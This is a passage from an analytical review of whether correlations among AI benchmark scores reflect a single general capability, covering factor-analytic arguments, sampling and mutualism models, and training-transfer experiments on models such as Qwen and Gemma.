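Krakauer subtracted the first component from the core battery and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that G hides trade-offs in which models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But subtracting a component from five benchmarks produces an average of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, so trade-offs aren't needed to explain the negative average.

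The pattern of the remainders is more interesting. The table compares the remainders with the correlations after removing the date trend, which don't have the same bias towards negative values.

| Pair | After subtracting the first component | After removing the date trend |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |
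| MMLU and each of the others | −0.40 to 0.01 | 0.76 to 0.79 |

Krakauer interprets MATH and GPQA Diamond as a reasoning group, and GSM8K and HumanEval as a group that tests the execution of procedures. The correlations in the last column support some such division because they fail the tetrad test for a single factor. The product of the two correlations within the groups is 0.77 (0.90 × 0.86). The product of the GSM8K/GPQA Diamond and MATH/HumanEval correlations can't exceed 0.47, even if MATH and HumanEval correlate perfectly.

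With 19 models, this is suggestive at best. The intervals around 0.90 and 0.47 overlap slightly, and Krakauer identified the groups from the same scores he used to describe them.

The groups could also reflect difficulty rather than different abilities. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier benchmarks, and two easy benchmarks can correlate more closely with each other than with a hard one, even if they all measure the same ability. Repeating the analysis with ranks or logits would help distinguish these explanations.

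None of this shows that models become worse at coding as they become better at reasoning. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, for 34 models released between 2024 and 2026. The two correlated at 0.72, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.85. However, the slope relating the two scores was five times as steep for Google's models as for DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's models went from being relatively strong in reasoning to being relatively strong in coding. The slopes for individual companies are uncertain because the sample averages fewer than four models per company.

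Zhu doesn't discuss Krakauer's thesis, but Zhu's data on 96 newer model settings offer a partial test of it. In July 2026, the 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variance. If G had kept weakening since early 2024, we might have expected lower figures. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different benchmarks and neither figure is adjusted for release date.

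Zhu also found some evidence of structure beyond the first component. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of practical work from scores on the other 11. The average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, so the advantage of three factors depends on the method as well as the scores.

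More models would not necessarily settle whether capability has one dimension or several. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, estimates the capability of 757 models with known release dates. It still leaves the question open, because too few models were tested on the same benchmarks for a factor analysis of the leftover correlations.

### Krakauer's verdict on mechanism

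Krakauer also asks whether G is only a statistical summary or reflects how models work. He tests this by subtracting each period's own first component and checking whether the remaining correlations stay the same from one period to the next. He takes groups of benchmarks that persist across periods to reflect a real division in how models compute, and groups that change to reflect which models were in the sample.

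In the four-benchmark battery, four of the six pairs had the same sign after March 2024 as in the period up to then, and all four were negative. But subtraction alone gives four benchmarks an average remainder of about −0.33, so we should expect many negative signs in both periods whether or not they reflect anything about computation.

The results for the core battery were less uniform. The remainder for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77, while the remainder for MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer concluded that the broad division between reasoning and execution is mechanistic, but that the finer connections depend on the population of models.

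Seven models in each period are too few to separate stable connections from unstable ones so cleanly. The fall from 0.92 to 0.13 is about two standard errors by Fisher's formula, which is only a rough guide for remainders. Krakauer also singled out this fall from ten pairs. The stable correlation has a simpler possible explanation. GSM8K was much easier than GPQA Diamond in both periods, and that difference could have produced the same negative remainder each time.

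## Whether shared correlation reflects a shared mechanism

Benchmark scores would correlate positively if models used one general capacity on every task, but other causes could produce the same correlations. Psychologists have proposed several such causes for human test scores, and there are more for AI models because developers decide what the models learn. Krakauer tried to identify the cause from the correlations themselves. Experiments that change a model's training are more informative, because the competing explanations predict different results for them.

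### One capacity or many small elements

Spearman's explanation, the simplest, is that models differ in one general capacity and every benchmark depends on it to some degree, called the benchmark's loading. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Anything that improves the capacity should raise every score in proportion to its loading. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 should gain one and a half times as much, in standard deviations, as one with a loading of 0.6.

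Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory produces the same correlations without a general capacity. Suppose performance depends on a very large number, N, of independent elements. In an AI model these might be facts, solution methods, or habits such as checking an answer. The strength of each element varies across models with a variance of 1. One test uses a random share p of the elements, another uses a random share q, and each score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. The two scores then have variances of pN and qN. The tests have about pqN elements in common, and only those make the scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is

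$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If one test uses 81% of the elements and another uses 64%, their correlation is √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. This equals √0.81 × √0.64, so the square root of each test's share behaves like a loading. Four tests that use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements therefore have the same correlations as four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one general factor, and they pass the same tetrad test. *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations* (McFarland, 2012) cites a 2007 proof by Bartholomew that Spearman's and Thomson's explanations are statistically indistinguishable.

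The two explanations still describe very different models. If each of 12 tests uses a random half of the elements, every correlation is 0.5, but only one element in 4,096 (2¹²) contributes to all 12 tests, and the average element contributes to six. Under sampling theory, then, tests can share many mechanisms without a single mechanism contributing to every score.

In Thomson's version, a test uses each element either fully or not at all. McFarland's simulation allowed intermediate weights. He generated scores on 10 tests that depended on either one ability or eight independent ones, and varied how consistently each ability helped across the tests. For each setting he produced 100 correlation tables, each based on 2,000 simulated test takers.

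When an ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the correlations averaged about zero. When abilities raised scores fairly consistently, the correlations averaged 0.27 with one ability and 0.43 with eight. The smallest correlation in each table averaged −0.23 with one ability and 0.08 with eight, so the eight abilities came closer to a positive manifold. This is probably because a test with a negative weight on the only ability correlates negatively with the others, whereas a test's negative weights on some of eight abilities are mostly offset by its positive weights on the rest. At the highest level of consistency, keeping only factors with eigenvalues above 1 left just one factor in 90 of the 100 tables generated from eight abilities.

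In the simulation, all eight abilities affected all ten tests, so it shows that several broad abilities can look like a single ability, but not that many narrow skills can.

### Abilities that help one another, and shared bottlenecks

Abilities could also start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed this in 2006 and called it mutualism. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary might learn more from a mathematics lesson, and the mathematics might help with reading.

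With two abilities, we can work out the correlation by hand. Let k₁ and k₂ be the levels that the abilities would reach separately. Suppose these are uncorrelated across test takers and have the same variance. Each point of one ability adds c points to the other, so the final levels are

$$x_1 = k_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = k_2 + c\,x_1$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$x_1 = \frac{k_1 + c\,k_2}{1-c^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{k_2 + c\,k_1}{1-c^2}$$

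Both final levels now contain k₁ and k₂. Their covariance is proportional to 2c and each variance to 1 + c², with the same constant, so

$$r = \frac{2c}{1+c^2}$$

If c is 0.3, r is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. That is slightly above the usual average correlation between human tests, even though the abilities were initially uncorrelated.

An AI model's abilities can help one another in this way only while training is changing the model's parameters. Mutualism therefore predicts that correlations between abilities grow during training. Researchers could test this prediction on saved copies of many models from several points in their training. However, scores near the guessing level would also make the early correlations weak.

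Process overlap theory, proposed by Kovacs and Conway in 2016, holds that each task needs some general processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, and some processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. Many tasks need the same general processes, and strength in a specific process can't make up for weakness in a general one, so a weak general process limits performance on many tasks. In this theory, the general factor summarises the resulting correlations but doesn't cause them.

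Answer format could be a bottleneck of this kind for AI models. Suppose two models can each solve 80% of the problems in a mathematics test and in a law test, but one always gives its answer in the required form and the other does so only half the time. The first would score 80% on both tests and the second 40%. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that more demanding formats lowered scores most for smaller models and those with less training. Format could therefore make scores correlate across benchmarks that otherwise have little in common.

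### Explanations specific to AI

Most language models learn from large collections of web text that cover mathematics, law, medicine and programming. A model trained on more of this text, or on a better selection of it, is likely to improve in all these subjects, even if it learns each separately.

Developers can also prepare models for particular benchmarks. The clearest abuse is training on leaked test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from "training on the test task", which means adding material relevant to a kind of task during pretraining, the long first stage of training. They don't consider the latter malpractice, but they found that it distorts comparisons between models.

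One such method can target many benchmarks at once. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking a sample of web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then training a classifier to score the rest of the collection. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so the method does more than find leaked questions.

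Preparing models for benchmarks can raise or lower the correlations between their scores. If one developer prepares its models for every benchmark and another for none, the scores will correlate positively. If one prepares for mathematics and the other for law, the correlation between mathematics and law scores will fall and may turn negative.

The explanations differ most in what they predict when a developer trains a model on mathematics alone:

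| Explanation | What connects the benchmarks | Expected effect on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One general capacity | Every task uses it | All rise, if the training improves the capacity |
| Sampling | Overlapping sets of small elements | They rise if they use the same elements |
| Mutualism | Abilities that strengthen one another | They rise as the abilities develop together |
| Process overlap | General processes that limit many tasks | They rise if the training widens a bottleneck |
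| Broad investment | Developers train many skills at once | They stay about the same |

### Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham (2025) describes two extremes that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

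Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. He applied a logit transform to scores on a 0–1 scale, then filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight.

The first principal component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The 12 largest weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. The ADeLe Team described the battery as mostly reasoning and mathematics, but the 12 benchmarks with these weights also include several on programming and one based on games.

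In a parallel analysis, the second component was only borderline significant. It has large positive weights on benchmarks of practical computer work and a factory-building game, and large negative weights on benchmarks of video, visual reasoning and the hardest mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

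Filling in missing scores may have exaggerated this contrast. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours were mostly other Claude models, their scores would have filled its gaps and made the family look more uniform. As with BenchPress, the predicted scores also make the all-positive first component weaker evidence.

Burnham saw the second component as some evidence for the contingent world, though "not very strong". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and practical computer work, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but acknowledged that such training could generalise well.

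### Giving every model the same preparation

If benchmarks correlate mainly because some developers prepare for all of them and others for few, the correlations should weaken once every model has had the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt provide a good test in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first posted in 2025). They trained 61 models from six families separately on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested the resulting 1,464 models on questions held back from training.

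They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measure | Before preparation | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
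| First component's share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The increase in τ from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks rank about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. In this group of models, uneven preparation had been reducing the agreement between benchmarks rather than creating it.

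The result doesn't show that the models share a general capacity, though. They ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their positions on the first component rose with the computing power used to train them. Preparing the models equally may have removed most of the other differences between them. Like greater model size, more computing power could have improved one general capacity or hundreds of separate skills. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, leaves open what the dominant factor is and says that data, architecture and training choices matter as well as scale.

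The choice of benchmarks may also have made the rankings agree more closely. Zhang and colleagues reasonably excluded six because of anomalies in the extra training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Most of the remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice.

In one check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific text from 2025, which no model could have seen because all the models had come out earlier. Among models without instruction training, the text-prediction rankings before the extra training agreed with the benchmark rankings after it at an average τ of 0.78. The common pattern therefore seems to reflect something the models already had rather than something the extra training created. Among instruction-trained models, the average was only 0.51.

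Preparation can also make related models look more different than they are. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further. The further-trained versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same short preparation. They first trained each model on one question with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for giving its most frequent answer.

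The average lead almost disappeared, although a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed ahead. Some of the original gap may have come from differences in how researchers tested their models. Even so, familiarity with this type of test seems to have raised scores on several mathematics benchmarks at once, as a shared bottleneck would. If a study included models with and without this familiarity, those benchmarks would correlate even if all the models reasoned equally well.

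### Training on one subject and testing on others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. One version used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers. Another learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
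|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics benchmarks | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Four other reasoning benchmarks | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Four benchmarks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The study gives 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0. About two thirds of the gain comes from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured 54.3 on ACPBench for the same base model, so the 10.7 probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the test. The gain is therefore weaker support for a general capacity than it appears. Without ACPBench, the average still rises from 36.6 to 46.2, a useful gain from training on mathematics alone.

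The imitation result is harder to reconcile with a single shared mechanism. The model's mathematics score rose by 22 points while its average on tasks that need little reasoning fell by more than half, so a developer can evidently do more than raise or lower one underlying ability.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the same collection of mathematics problems to train two different models by reinforcement learning. These are some of the scores before and after training:

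| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
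| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, the two models' scores changed in opposite directions, though some of the changes were under one point. If a study tested copies of Qwen with different amounts of this training, mathematics and tool use scores would probably correlate negatively, while in copies of Gemma they would probably correlate positively. The sign of the correlation would depend on the starting model as well as on what the two tasks have in common.

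Even the same starting model can respond differently to mathematics training. Qwen's IFEval score rose slightly in Huan and colleagues' experiment but fell by 6.6 points here. Small differences in training or testing can apparently determine whether a skill seems to transfer.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each from mathematics, programming, or knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered the average across the other two areas by 1.8 points. Programming scores rose, so the loss came from the knowledge tasks. Training on knowledge tasks raised mathematics scores but, oddly, lowered scores on knowledge tasks.

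Hu and colleagues conclude that transfer is limited and that this holds across base models. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model, the direction of the effect changed, and scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. Limited transfer still seems a fair description of both results.

In the widest comparison, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from each of six areas. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another area. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do improved mainly with training on those same tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a smaller Qwen model. The model's mathematics scores improved whichever of four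 subjects it was trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed with training on other subjects.

A correlation can't represent this imbalance because it is the same in both directions. A single general capacity doesn't easily explain it either. If training on logic improves mathematics by raising a capacity that both use, training on mathematics should also improve logic. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest instead that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reasoning practice helped them use it.

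Models may transfer methods between problems rather than knowledge of a subject. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share the target problems' topic with training on problems that share their solution approach. Across five models and two sets of topics, training on the shared approach helped more in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one set and 14.3 in the other. The same-topic problems were worded more like the target problems, so surface resemblance doesn't explain the result.

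Cheng, Huang and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training, and grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The researchers explain transfer by assuming that a model has a stock of strategies and that training makes some more likely and others less likely. On this account, performance improves on tasks that need the favoured strategies and gets worse on the rest.

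This is close to Thomson's sampling theory, with strategies as the elements. Of the explanations above, sampling probably fits the training experiments best, because it allows training to transfer to some tasks but not others. However, the theory needs to add competition between elements, because strengthening one strategy can displace another.

### Unfamiliar tasks and components inside models

Burnham suggested finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models could not have seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. One difficulty he saw is that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Another is that new benchmarks tend to attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the selection.

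An experiment with logic puzzles comes close to such a test. Cheng, Hao and colleagues generated new zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 70 to 87% on MATH500 but 1% or less on the puzzles. The researchers' own model of the same size, whose training included such puzzles, scored 77% on MATH500 and 39% on the puzzles.

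Skill in mathematics wasn't enough for these puzzles. The result doesn't rule out a general capacity, because scores that close to zero may partly reflect an unfamiliar answer format, and nobody measured how often such puzzles appeared in the models' pretraining. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted psychological tests for AI models and found that overall results correlated strongly with ordinary benchmarks, which suggests such a capacity, but they compared only 10 models.

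Evidence from inside models would be more direct. Huan and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and measured how far its average moved after training. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation. They took the smaller shift as a sign that reinforcement learning better preserves a model's existing knowledge.

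On tasks with little reasoning, however, the shifts were almost identical (36.9 and 38.2), although the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. The size of the shift therefore can't explain why imitation did so much damage. The measure also doesn't identify any component that several tasks use. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would need to find a component active on many kinds of task, disable it, and see whether performance falls on all of them. They would also need to disable other components of the same size for comparison, since damaging any large part of a model might lower every score.

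### How each side can answer the evidence

A proponent of a general capacity can reply that these training experiments are a poor way to change it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, on models that had already had a long pretraining. If pretraining builds the general capacity, brief training on mathematics might only change how a model uses it. A general factor can also coexist with specific skills, so uneven transfer is unsurprising. And when Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six areas together, the result usually matched or beat training on one area alone, so the skills did not seem to compete much.

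Someone who thinks the correlation is contingent can reply that equal preparation removes only the differences in the last part of developers' work. Developers would still differ in their years of spending on broader data and larger models, which might have improved each skill separately. If the remaining differences were mostly in total investment, we would expect a strong first component like the one Zhang and colleagues found.

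Neither of Burnham's extremes is strictly true. Mathematics training often improves programming, so developers don't have to train every skill separately. But the same training can make a model worse at using tools or following instructions, so they aren't just raising one ability. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the balance between gains and losses could be different in the much larger models that now lead the benchmarks.

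A useful next study would give equal preparation to models trained with the same amount of computing power but on different data. If their benchmark scores still correlated strongly, total investment would be a much less convincing explanation for the correlation. Leading developers could run this study more easily than outsiders, who usually can't retrain the best models.

### Uses that don't depend on the answer

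Ranking models and predicting missing scores require only that the correlations continue to hold, whether the models have one general capacity or many separate ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, used results on five benchmarks to predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.9 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. On 27 newly released models, its median error was 4.8 points using only older data and five scores from each new model.

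Researchers can also measure how broadly a model performs without saying what causes it. Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, and propose checking how steadily success declines as tasks get harder. Someone must still choose the tasks and decide how to weight them. The ADeLe Team's 18 predefined abilities don't depend on correlations across models either. When the team used them to predict whether 15 models would succeed on questions from unfamiliar tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

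The cause of the correlations matters when developers change how they train models. If benchmarks correlate because companies pay to improve many skills at once, the correlations could weaken as soon as companies cut spending on some of those skills. Predictions based on older models would then fail for the neglected skills, even if they had been accurate for years. A company that trains a model only on programming also can't rely on a correlation table to predict whether the model's medical advice will improve. It would have to test the advice before and after training.
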